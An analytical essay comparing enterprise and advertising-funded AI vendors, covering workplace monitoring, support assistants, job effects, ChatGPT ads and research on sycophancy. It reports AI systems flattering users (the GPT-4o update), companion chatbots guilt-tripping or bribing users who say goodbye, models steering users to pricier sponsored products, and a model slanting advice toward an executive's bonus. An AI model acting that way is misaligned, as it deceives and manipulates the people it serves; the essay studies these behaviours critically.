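Jason Fried, whose company 37signals sells software to small businesses, thought this split between buyers and users explained why so much office software was bad. In a 2007 post on his company's blog, Signal v. Noise, he wrote that vendors end up "building for the buyers, not the users". He was also promoting his own products, which were bought by the people who used them, but several readers gave examples that supported him. One described a help-desk program set up to give managers reports on technical staff,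 when the staff needed a quick way to record problems. Another had worked for a vendor that took its features from the checklists of buyers who would never use the product. An employee of SAP, a large business software company, partly disagreed, saying that people who used its back-office screens all day liked them and that only occasional users got lost.

In *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, a paper on software for groups, Grudin (1988) explained why companies build features that staff don't want. One of his examples is a program that finds a free hour for a meeting. It saves time for the manager who calls the meeting, but everyone else has to keep an electronic calendar up to date. Grudin argued that the people who decide what to build are managers themselves, so they easily see the benefit to managers and overlook the extra work for others.

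But Grudin was explaining why such programs failed. Staff did not keep their calendars, so the program treated every hour as free and booked meetings that clashed. They could defeat a tool by not giving it information. Monitoring software takes away much of that power because it collects data from work that people have to do anyway. AI can then go through calls, messages and video that no manager would have time to review. An employer may therefore pay for monitoring that staff would reject if they could choose. Such monitoring is a hard case for the claim that selling to businesses aligns a vendor with workers.

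### Microsoft's office software

In 2020, Microsoft offered organisations a Productivity Score, a number from 0 to 800 that measured how fully they were using its office software. A preview version also showed the names of individual employees and what they had done over 28 days. After about a week of criticism, Microsoft (2020) removed the names and limited the measures of communication, meetings and teamwork to totals for the whole organisation. It said the score "was never designed to score individual users".

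People who had not signed the contract could therefore still change the product. Microsoft probably lost little from the change, though, because it did not need the names to encourage more use of its software. An organisation's total score was enough to show managers where staff could use more of it.

Five years later, Microsoft planned a feature for Teams, its messaging and meetings program, that detects where employees are when their laptops join the office Wi-Fi. *Microsoft Teams can now track what room you're in* (Gioino, 2026) reports that it can identify a building or, on some networks, a room. Microsoft postponed the launch several times, citing design changes, but Windows Latest (2026) attributes the delay to privacy complaints and dates the rollout to June 2026. By then Microsoft had renamed the feature "workplace check-in" and was describing its purpose as collaboration, "not compliance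 or oversight", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's controversial Wi‑Fi tracking in Teams is back*.

The feature is off by default, and an administrator cannot consent for an employee. How much this protects staff depends on whether they can refuse without consequences. Michael Zimmer, an information scientist, told Gioino that the only person on a team who left it off might look like a poor team player. The legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa said most workers don't feel they can opt out of such practices and keep their jobs. Another researcher, Jessica Vitak, said it was unclear whether administrators could still see the location of someone who had opted out. Many employers, including Microsoft, now require staff to come to the office, and they could use the feature to enforce that rule, whatever its designers intended.

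### AI that watches and scores workers

Some vendors sell products whose main purpose is to monitor workers. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2021 report that Teleperformance, one of the world's largest call-centre contractors, used AI to analyse video and sound from cameras in the homes of workers in Colombia. The system logged people as "idle" if they did not touch the keyboard or mouse for a set time. If it detected someone eating at their desk or looking at a phone, it sent a screenshot to a manager.

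More recent products combine monitoring with help. According to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*, Burger King announced a chatbot called Patty in 2026 that runs in employees' headsets, warns them when a soda machine is running low, and tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you. Employees can't use the headset for the warnings without also accepting the monitoring.

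Acemoglu and colleagues compare two apps that they suspect are technically similar. Empowerment Companion guides cleaners through their tasks and uses a camera to check that they have finished. Amazon uses its Flex app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. The economists consider Empowerment Companion potentially pro-worker, but not Flex, and attribute the difference to the companies' intentions. They acknowledge that employers might one day find Empowerment Companion more profitable if used the way Amazon uses Flex. In that case, a vendor paid by employers would have reason to sell them a version designed to control workers.

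In Moskovitz's October 2025 interview with Stratechery, the interviewer proposed that the most valuable workplace AI might be the kind that eliminates jobs, since an assistant is useful only if staff choose to use it. Moskovitz answered that AI could do useful work without anyone changing their habits. He said Asana should automatically compile a dossier on each employee at performance review time and send it to their reviewer. The company had not done this yet, he said, although reviewers could already get a dossier by prompting an AI tool.

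A dossier might help an employee by reminding her manager in December of good work she did in January, but it might harm someone who spends hours calming angry clients by phone if Asana has no record of those calls. Moskovitz was talking about reviews at his own company. If Asana sold the idea to customers, it would have a reason to make the dossiers automatic, because it charges for AI partly by use, and writing a dossier on every employee uses more tokens than writing them on request. Automatic dossiers would not require employees to do anything, so employees could not defeat them the way Grudin's office workers defeated the meeting scheduler.

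Monitoring also weakens the contrast between revenue from businesses and revenue from advertising. Fortune's *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026) reports that researchers logged 121 instances of nine monitoring platforms sending workers' data to outside companies, including Meta. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) reports that the data included names and email addresses, and that the platforms did not clearly disclose the practice. An employer can buy ad-free software and still, perhaps without knowing it, pass information about its staff to a company that depends on advertising revenue.

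### What monitoring does to workers

About two in three American workers experience electronic monitoring, according to the California Labor Lab's *The Impacts of Electronic Monitoring on Worker Mental Health* (2026). Employers seem to get less from it than they expect. A 2022 analysis by the management researcher Daniel Ravid, described in Scientific American, combined studies of more than 23,000 people in laboratories, call centres, offices and police forces. He found no correlation between monitoring and performance, but monitored people tended to feel more stress.

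Monitoring could still work in some cases even if its average effect is zero, and randomised trials have found some. *Money or Monitoring* (2025) describes an experiment at a Chinese car manufacturer that randomly varied how closely it monitored new employees and whether it paid them a signing bonus. Managers gave closely monitored employees better performance ratings, but more of those employees quit. The bonuses led to longer hours and fewer resignations without significantly improving performance. The monitoring result is direct evidence that the interests of buyer and user can conflict, because the employer got better-rated work from people who were more likely to leave. Quitting is also stronger evidence of dislike than a survey answer, because it means giving up a job.

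Kala and Lyons (2025), in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, tested monitoring software on workers in an online labour market. The software had no significant effect on average, but output fell when managers did not explain why they were using it or why they had stopped. Scientific American, describing what appears to be the same experiment, reports that the best workers' productivity fell by nearly 20% after they got permission, without explanation, to turn the software off. Productivity did not fall among top workers who learned that they had earned the privilege through good work. So the same software can have different effects depending on what the manager says about it, which the vendor does not control.

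Older forms of monitoring can cost an employer money too. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Really Kneaded?*, studied a large German bakery chain that asked its staff which in-store checklists wasted the most time, then dropped two of them in a random half of its shops. Sales rose in those shops, and far fewer store managers left. The checklists were not digital tools, but if monitoring software has similar effects, some employers are paying for products that harm their staff and their own sales.

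The evidence on health is harder to interpret. LPE Project's *Your Boss is Probably Spying on You* links more intensive productivity monitoring in the United States to anxiety, working at unsafe speeds and serious injury. This may be partly because warehouses are both dangerous and heavily monitored. GAO's *Digital Surveillance* (2025), in which the US Congress's audit office reviewed 122 studies, found both benefits and harms. Monitoring can detect heart problems, for example, but can also push people to work fast enough to hurt themselves. Scientific American reports that headbands that track brainwaves nearly eliminated accidents caused by fatigue at an Australian mining company. It also cites a study in which monitored truck drivers broke the limits on driving hours less often but crashed more.

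End customers can suffer too. Bussewitz interviewed a pharmacist, Lannie Duong, who met patients with conditions such as diabetes and often needed an interpreter. Managers tracked the length of her appointments and told her to spend less time on each. A vendor that sold them the tracking software would have served the buyer's wish for shorter appointments, to the detriment of Duong and her patients.

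Employers nevertheless keep buying monitoring products, a market that Scientific American forecasts will exceed $4 billion in 2026. The magazine quotes the psychologist Cornelius König saying that many companies end up with "terabytes of data on a drive somewhere" and no idea what to do with it. The case for enterprise vendors depends on businesses being able to judge whether a product is useful, and many apparently can't do that with monitoring products.

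### Assistants that help staff

Employers also buy AI that makes their staff's work easier. The best-known evidence is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), a study of 5,172 customer support agents at a large American software company and its subcontractors. The company gave them a chat assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models. It followed each conversation and suggested replies, which the agents could edit or ignore. Agents received it at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

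Agents with access to the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled and least experienced resolved about 30% more, and assisted agents with two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six. The most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little.

Agents also seem to have learned from the assistant, because they still did better during software outages, when it made no suggestions, than they had before they got it. Customers were more polite and asked to speak to a manager less often. Fewer agents left, mainly because more of the newer ones stayed, whereas monitoring at the Chinese car manufacturer had the opposite effect. The drop in departures is better evidence than productivity that the tool made the job more bearable.

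This was an early system. The economists published their first draft in April 2023, and AI can now do far more of a support agent's job. The study shows what employer-bought AI could do for staff when it could only suggest replies. It is weaker evidence about products that can resolve a query by themselves.

A larger experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, had similar results. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), Ni, Wang and colleagues randomly gave some of the company's human chat agents an assistant that diagnosed shoppers' problems and proposed solutions. Alibaba developed the assistant in 2023, so it too was an early system. Two of the six researchers work for the company. Agents with the assistant finished chats faster and received better ratings from shoppers, and those with previously low ratings improved the most. But shoppers were just as likely as before to come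 back with the same problem within three days.

The best agents' ratings fell when they used the assistant, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and Ni and colleagues found that the best ones spent longer away from each chat when they used the assistant. The researchers think the assistant disrupted a way of working that had served those agents well. An employer that looked only at average results would buy the tool for everyone and could make its best agents' work harder.

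Both assistants help beginners most, so they fit what Acemoglu and colleagues call expertise-levelling technology, which can make experienced agents less valuable to the employer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also note that the AI learns from the best agents' conversations, and ask whether those agents should be paid for the data. If top agents simply follow the AI's suggestions, later versions will have fewer good examples to learn from.

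### What employers did with the gains

In the support team of 100 described earlier, a 15% gain would let each worker handle 690 queries a month instead of 600. If the number of queries stayed the same, the retailer would need only 87 people. It could dismiss 13, cut everyone's hours at the same pay, or let staff spend longer on each shopper. The support study cannot show which option employers prefer, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or the company's total employment.

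Salesforce, which sells software for managing support staff and also employs them, reported a much larger cut. In a 2025 podcast interview, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said AI had helped him reduce the company's support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. The company said it had moved hundreds of them to jobs in areas such as sales. That means fewer than 1,000, so at least three quarters of the reduction must have come from people leaving the company or moving elsewhere. Salesforce sells the AI agents it credits with the savings, so Benioff was also advertising them.

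A 15% gain in productivity could not explain a 44% cut in staff. If Salesforce received as many queries as before, each remaining worker would have had to handle 80% more, or AI would have had to resolve 44% of them without human help. Employers save far more when AI completes the work than when it helps employees do it.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, shows that an employer can also take automation too far. In February 2024 it said its AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered, and Klarna began recruiting people again. But it kept the assistant, and that November it said the AI was doing the work of 853 agents. Klarna resumed recruiting because customers needed people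 to talk to, which helped some workers, but probably not all those who had lost work in the meantime.

OpenAI supplied the technology for Klarna's assistant. The company was best known for a consumer product, but that did not protect support workers at Klarna's contractors, because in this case it was selling to a business.

Payroll records give a broader view than company announcements. In August 2025, Brynjolfsson and two other Stanford economists, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, published an analysis of data from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones, even after accounting for firm-wide shocks. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use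 AI to automate work rather than to help them do it.

That can be consistent with the support study, where beginners gained the most, because an assistant can make each beginner more productive and still lead an employer to hire fewer of them. Newer systems can also do some beginners' jobs entirely. Other evidence from the time suggests smaller effects. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours through 2024.

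Neither result can show whether enterprise vendors are worse for workers than consumer companies. The American records show a person's age, occupation and employer, but not whether the employer used Claude, ChatGPT or no AI. A young programmer counts as exposed because of the tasks in her job, regardless of which vendor's product might automate them. To isolate the effect of a vendor's business model, economists would need to compare similar employers that bought from different kinds of vendor. Even that would be difficult, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell businesses many of the same kinds of product.

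### How much say workers have

A defender of enterprise vendors can reply that this account understates employees' influence. Staff often choose a tool before their employer does. Asana, for example, spread through large companies after small groups within them adopted it. A vendor that grows this way has to please its users, at least until it has a contract with their employer.

Employees can also ignore the tools their employer buys. Moskovitz told Stratechery that companies often buy chatbot licences for everyone and end up with many unused seats. A vendor that charges per seat still collects its fee until the contract ends, but it risks losing the renewal. A vendor that charges for usage earns nothing from a person who never opens the product, so it has a stronger reason to make something staff want. But it could also increase usage without persuading staff to use the product. Moskovitz's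 answer to unused seats is to build AI into a company's workflow, where it runs without anyone having to open a chatbot.

Employees can choose or ignore a writing assistant, but not a camera that monitors them. Workers usually need to act together or have the law on their side to limit monitoring or stop an employer from imposing a tool. Hollywood's screenwriters, for example, went on strike for almost five months in 2023 and won a contract under which studios can't require writers to use AI software, though writers may use it if the studio agrees. The contract changed how studios could deploy any AI model, including ChatGPT and Claude, without requiring vendors to change their products or prices.

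Employees can sometimes influence the tools they use without formal bargaining. The German bakery chain asked its workers which checklists to remove, and after the trial it cut monitoring across the whole company, dropping a checklist that staff found demeaning but keeping one that helped to coordinate production. The chain also had a commercial reason to act on what staff said, since sales had risen in the trial. An employer that profits from a tool its staff dislike has no such reason.

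Workers' legal protection from monitoring depends on where they work. Michele Molè, an employment law researcher, told Scientific American that workers in the European Union have much stronger privacy rights than Americans, and argued that new labour laws should apply to the vendors of monitoring software as well as to employers. Such laws would give vendors a direct reason to consider the people their software monitors. In the United States, by contrast, federal agencies in 2025 withdrew their earlier guidance on digital surveillance or began reviewing whether it fitted the new administration's priorities, according to GAO.

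*Contested Transparency*, a study of more than 21,000 European workplaces by Belloc, Burdin and colleagues, found that those with employee representatives, such as works councils, used digital monitoring more than those without. Heavy monitoring may lead workers to seek representation, which would explain part of the pattern. Staff may also accept monitoring more readily when someone they trust can limit how the employer uses the data. If so, vendors might sell more monitoring software in workplaces where staff have some control over it.

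## Whether revenue from attention makes an assistant serve its users worse

When advertisers pay for a free chatbot, the buyer and the user are different people, just as they are when an employer buys one for its workers. Amodei thinks the advertising arrangement is more harmful, because advertisers pay for attention.

Advertising can make an assistant worse only if it affects how the company builds the model. Because the company earns more when people use the assistant more, its staff might track how often people return, how long they stay and whether they approve of the answers. They could then use those figures to decide which version of the model to release, or as a reward during training, which would strengthen whatever behavior raises them. Better answers raise the figures, but so can flattery or remarks that make it awkward to end the conversation. Flattery is a form of sycophancy,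 a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest.

Revenue other than advertising can also start this process. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) compares the developer of an assistant that people rely on for months to a trustee, who must act in someone else's interest. Lange argues that if measures of engagement, retention or satisfaction shape the model, the developer can have a conflict of loyalty even when no user is harmed. That would also apply to a subscription-funded company that trained its models on those measures.

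### Advertisers and subscribers

Suppose a conversation costs a vendor 2 cents in computing and brings in 3 cents from advertisers. Each extra conversation then earns the vendor a cent, whether or not it helps the user.

A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in no more money by talking more. If she has 300 conversations a month, the vendor spends $6 on computing and keeps $14. If she has 100, it spends $2 and keeps $18. The vendor would earn the most if she kept paying and hardly used the product, but people who hardly use a product tend to cancel. If 10% of light users cancel each month, the average light user pays for ten months and brings in $180 after computing costs. The average heavy user brings in more than that if fewer than about 7.8% of heavy users cancel each month.

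A subscription vendor also has a reason to bring people back, but a weaker one than a vendor funded by advertising. Once a subscriber is sure to renew, another hour of conversation only adds to the vendor's costs. An advertising-funded vendor keeps earning from more use as long as people keep seeing advertisements.

A subscription still brings OpenAI far more per person than advertising does. At the end of August 2026, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, so its $1 billion in annualised advertising revenue came to at most about $1 a year for each user. ChatGPT Go, the cheapest subscription, costs $8 a month in the United States, or $96 a year. The advertising average includes subscribers who see no advertisements and people in countries that had none yet, so each user who did see them brought in more. Even so,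 OpenAI probably had much more to gain from persuading a free user to subscribe than from keeping her talking for another ten minutes.

### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT became noticeably sycophantic in April 2025, almost ten months before it carried any advertisements. On April 24 and 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

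OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

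OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy when it checked the update before release, and its automated tests looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares the results with the old one. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, people's preferences between answers, and "usage patterns". The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later said this was "the wrong call".

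In November 2025, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries gave more detail in The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright. Employees told them that users in tests had been more likely to return daily to this version, and that this result had outweighed the testers' doubts. The reporters also described an internal October memo with a goal of increasing ChatGPT's daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

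According to both accounts, measures of approval or return visits affected which model people got, and according to OpenAI's, approval also entered training. This is most of the process that critics of advertising worry about, and it happened at a company that sold subscriptions and was competing for users. Advertising could make the problem worse, but it could not have caused this case.

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considered it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all. An enterprise vendor could make the same mistake, because office workers can also give responses a thumbs-up. OpenAI reversed the update within days and promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release. It is less clear whether it would have acted as quickly on a milder change that users liked and nobody complained about.

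### Companion apps that discourage people from leaving

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, provide more direct evidence on keeping users from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how six of these apps responded when a user said goodbye. Users did so in 11% to 23% of conversations across the three datasets the researchers checked, and more often in long conversations, so an app can often detect when someone is about to leave.

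The researchers had GPT-4o play a human user in 200 conversations on each app. In each one, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether the chatbot's reply to the goodbye was manipulative. Some replies implied that the user was leaving too soon or would hurt the chatbot by going, while others promised a secret or a selfie if the user stayed. In some, the chatbot role-played grabbing the user's arm.

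| App | Carried advertisements | Sold premium extras | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 59.0% |
| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 57.0% |
| Replika | No | Yes | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | No | Yes | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | No | 0% |

The two apps that manipulated users most often carried advertisements, which fits Amodei's argument. But Chai also carried advertisements, and it had the lowest rate of the five apps that sold extras. The two that sold extras without advertisements manipulated users in more than a quarter of goodbyes. Flourish, a wellness app, is a public benefit corporation like Anthropic, so its result could reflect its purpose as well as its source of revenue. Six apps are too few to separate these explanations. On several of the apps, users create the characters, so a clingy reply may come from the way a user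 wrote the character rather than from the company's training.

A second study tested whether the tactics work. De Freitas and colleagues paid 1,161 American adults to talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The chatbot answered each person with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. On average, people who got the polite farewell stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot instead said it wanted to tell people one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the polite farewell.

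Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger led people to write more after all five manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

An extra 82 seconds is not much, and a single session with a stranger's chatbot may not resemble months with a familiar one. In another experiment, the same tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to quit the app or criticise it to others, especially when the chatbot was needy or coercive. When users quit, a subscription company loses future payments and an advertising-funded company loses future views, though the advertising-funded company may already have earned something from the extra minutes. Whether manipulation is profitable therefore depends on how quickly people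 leave, and a company of either kind that looks only at this week's figures will overestimate the benefit.

### When users can protect themselves

Economists have modelled whether competition limits the harm from advertising, and their answers depend on what they assume about users. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models an AI search service that decides for each query whether to include an advertisement. An ad-free answer makes the user more likely to return and eventually subscribe, so the service should include an advertisement only when the immediate revenue exceeds that long-term value.

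Competition pushes that decision towards ad-free answers. In the model, the probability that a user engages with an answer is

eᵛ ÷ (eᵛ + eʳ),

where v is the value of the answer to her and r is the value of her best alternative. Suppose an ad-free answer has a value of 1 and an answer with an advertisement has a value of 0. If the alternative is also worth 0, she engages with the ad-free answer 73% of the time and with the other 50% of the time. If a rival improves until the alternative is worth 1, those figures fall to 50% and 27%. The answer with the advertisement loses 46% of its audience and the ad-free answer loses 32%, so the improved rival makes advertising relatively less attractive.

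In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, services with many ads earned more at first but lost users, and removing the ads later did not fully repair the damage. These results follow from assuming that repeated advertising drives people away and that they can switch services freely.

Acemoglu, Huttenlocher, Ozdaglar and Siderius reach a gloomier conclusion in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (2024), a model of social media platforms. They assume that some users think ads are more informative than they are. Those users overpay, and their inflated demand also raises prices for everyone else.

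A simplified example shows how advertising can hurt both the users who believe it and those who don't. Suppose a product costs nothing to make, five careful users value it at $60, and five others value it at $40. The seller earns the most by charging $40 and selling to all ten, so each careful user gains $20. Advertisements then convince the other five that the product is worth $70. The seller now earns the most by charging $60, so the five who believed the advertisements lose $20 each and the careful users gain nothing. In the model by Acemoglu and his three co-authors, competition doesn't fix this, because digital advertising makes sellers and platforms compete less fiercely. They find that a tax on digital advertisements could help.

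The two models disagree about competition mainly because users in Zhang and colleagues' model react to what harms them, while some users in the other model don't notice it. People can see a banner ad under an answer and may switch assistants if it annoys them, but a flattered user feels well served and has no obvious reason to switch. If attention revenue harms people through sycophancy, competition may do little to protect them and could even encourage vendors to flatter.

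In the monopoly model by Ji and colleagues, advertising can fund service for people whom a subscription company would leave out. Such a company may refuse to offer a decent cheap plan because customers on expensive plans would switch to it. The model calls a person's value to the company, after allowing for that loss, her virtual value:

v(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ)) ÷ f(θ).

Here θ is how much she values quality, F(θ) is the share of people who value it less than she does, and f(θ) is how common people like her are. If people's valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the virtual value simplifies to 2θ − 1, which is negative for everyone below 0.5. A company that sold only subscriptions would therefore give half the population nothing useful. Someone with a θ of 0.4 has a virtual value of −0.2 for each unit of quality. Ignoring the cost of computing and any harm the advertisements did to the service,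 the company would want to serve her if advertising brought in more than 0.2 per unit.

This result holds only if better answers make advertisements more valuable. If advertisers paid the same however good the assistant was, advertising would give the company no reason to improve the free plan. Advertising might also make answers less useful by discouraging people from sharing information with the assistant. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users in which 27% said they would be less willing to use personalised features if the assistant carried advertisements.

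### Advertising in ChatGPT

In May 2024, Sam Altman called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads, and began the test in the United States on February 9. By August, it had expanded ads to several other countries. By October 21, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

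OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) and *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) set out its rules for ads in ChatGPT. Ads appear only on the free and Go plans, labeled and separate from the answer. OpenAI does not show them to people it knows or predicts to be under 18, or near topics such as health and politics. It chooses ads using the current conversation and, if the user allows it, past chats. It says advertisers cannot see conversations and do not influence answers. People on the free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

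OpenAI also says, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." This rules out the measure Amodei complained about in social media, but it does not mention daily return visits or approval, the measures involved in the GPT-4o episode.

OpenAI's incentives also depend on how advertisers pay. If they pay each time someone sees an advertisement, OpenAI earns more from extra conversations. By August, most campaigns used bids based on clicks or on outcomes such as purchases. That gives OpenAI less reason to prolong a conversation that isn't leading to a purchase, but more reason to want it to lead to one. Anthropic raised concerns about this second incentive in its essay on advertising, with the example of the user who sleeps badly.

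Some topics are hard to keep separate from advertising. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) relays campaign results for WeightWatchers and for Dose, a wellness brand. Their ads could appear beside a recipe request without breaking the rule about health, even though a person asking for low-calorie recipes may well be thinking about her health.

The best available measurements show little overlap between advertisements and answers. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (2026) describes 50,006 American prompts about things people might buy. Search Engine Land reports that ChatGPT cited the advertiser in 3.63% of the answers that appeared above an advertisement, and mentioned its brand in 4.44%. If OpenAI were letting advertisers pay to appear in answers, those figures should be higher. About one advertisement in seven was off-topic, which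 also suggests that the system that selects advertisements is not closely connected to the one that writes answers.

SE Ranking sells tools for getting noticed in search results, and its study did not compare these answers with ones from accounts without advertisements. The study also cannot show whether OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to keep people talking or to steer them towards subjects that attract advertisers. Built In's *How to Make Brand Content More Visible in AI Search* describes a drop in ChatGPT's citations that was deepest three weeks after advertising began. The cause is difficult to identify because OpenAI released a new model at about the same time and had designed it to summarise more and list fewer links.

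OpenAI said in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but the announcement gave no figures. Trust is also a poor test for hidden influence, because people who can't detect a bias have no reason to trust the answers less. *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that labeling ads doesn't solve this, because users can't check whether OpenAI has adjusted the answers.

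### Models that recommend sponsored products

Several experiments tested what models do when a company tells them to favour a sponsor. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models. After only a gentle instruction, most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative.

No major assistant works this way, as far as public documents show. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares products from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta and finds no publicly documented system that auctions places inside the text of an answer. The experiments therefore show what could happen if companies changed their rules.

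We may learn more from the flight test about business customers than about advertising. A travel agency that buys access to a model can give it the same instruction, to favour whichever airline pays the agency the most. The traveller would still pay double, even though the vendor would earn only its usual fees and the model would be following its customer's instructions reliably, as enterprise buyers want.

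Users can sometimes protect themselves with a simple request. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reran the test on 12 models with different user requests. The most effective request, asking for a comparison table, cut recommendations of the sponsored flight by an average factor of 47 for ten openly available models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. But users who don't suspect a sponsor are unlikely to ask for a table.

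Experiments with real shoppers are more reassuring about the harm. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi and colleagues had a total of 2,012 participants choose eBooks in two experiments. According to the summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), people were much more likely to pick a sponsored book when an AI promoted it than when it appeared as a sponsored listing in ordinary search results. They were not significantly more likely to prefer $1 to keeping the book, so the persuasion did not clearly leave them with worse books. But the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, and a bad eBook is a small loss. They warn that the results may not apply to financial products or repeated use.

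An ad-free assistant can also pass on the effects of advertising. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents on a simulated store. When the store placed its preferred products in sponsored slots, an agent built on GPT-5.6 made the best purchase 63.3% of the time, down from 100%. Moving a worse product into a sponsored slot raised the number of times the agent bought it from 0 to 48 out of 60. The store had this effect without paying the AI vendor, so a company whose purchasing agent shops on such sites would face the same risk even if its vendor sold no ads.

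### Sycophancy in models sold to businesses

Claude can be sycophantic even though Anthropic has promised to keep it free of advertising. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, tested five AI assistants, including two versions of Claude, and found all five sycophantic. They also examined the kind of data developers use for training, in which people choose between two answers, and found that people tended to prefer answers that matched their own views. A developer that trains on such choices rewards the model for agreeing with users, whether it plans to sell the model to businesses or show advertisements beside it.

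Those models are old, and developers have since worked to reduce the problem, but later models can still slant their advice to suit the person they serve. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested whether models adjust business advice to suit an executive's bonus. In an example from the paper, a chief executive will receive a bonus if operating income reaches $9.8 million, and the forecast is $30,000 short. Cancelling a research project would save $75,000 that quarter. In its written reasoning, the model noted the bonus and wrote that its assessment had to be objective. It then advised treating the $525,000 already spent as a sunk cost and moving the money to existing products, for a better short-term return.

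That advice could be right, and one example can't establish how often models behave this way, but it illustrates a risk that a consumer chatbot is less likely to pose. The chief executive may also decide whether to renew the contract, so the vendor has a commercial reason to keep her satisfied. If the model's advice serves her bonus, the company may lose a valuable project and the researchers may lose their jobs. Business buyers can test for this, and shareholders have good reason to want such tests, but an executive who likes the advice may not run them.

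### Free access

Supporters of advertising argue that most people will never pay for an assistant. Kim (2026), in *Of course they're putting ads in AI*, estimated that 5–10% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had subscriptions. The rest mostly wanted help with things like emails, information and advice, which Kim thought they would not consider worth a monthly fee. Kim works for Andreessen Horowitz, a technology venture capital firm, and ended the article by inviting founders of AI advertising start-ups to get in touch.

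People already had free access without advertisements, though. ChatGPT had a free version for more than three years before it carried any, and Anthropic offers a free version of Claude. Money from subscribers, business customers and investors can pay for free users up to a point. Advertising is more useful for improving the free service, with more messages or a stronger model, and for giving the company a reason to keep offering it if investors lose patience. In August, advertising brought in about $1 per user per year, which probably did not yet cover much of the cost of ChatGPT's free service.

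The defence is strongest for people who would otherwise have no useful assistant. For someone who can't afford $96 a year, a free assistant that shows a labelled advertisement for groceries under its answer may be a good deal. She would be worse off if the company also trained it to flatter her or keep her talking. Advertising doesn't require that training, and even an expensive assistant with no advertisements can have it.

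## Whether business customers are well served

The safest claim in favor of enterprise vendors seems to be that they serve their buyers well. A retailer that pays for AI wants useful work, and the vendor wants the retailer to keep paying. But this gives the vendor a reason to provide good service only if the retailer can tell good AI from bad, can leave without much trouble, and doesn't end up paying for work it doesn't need.

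### Judging a model before buying it

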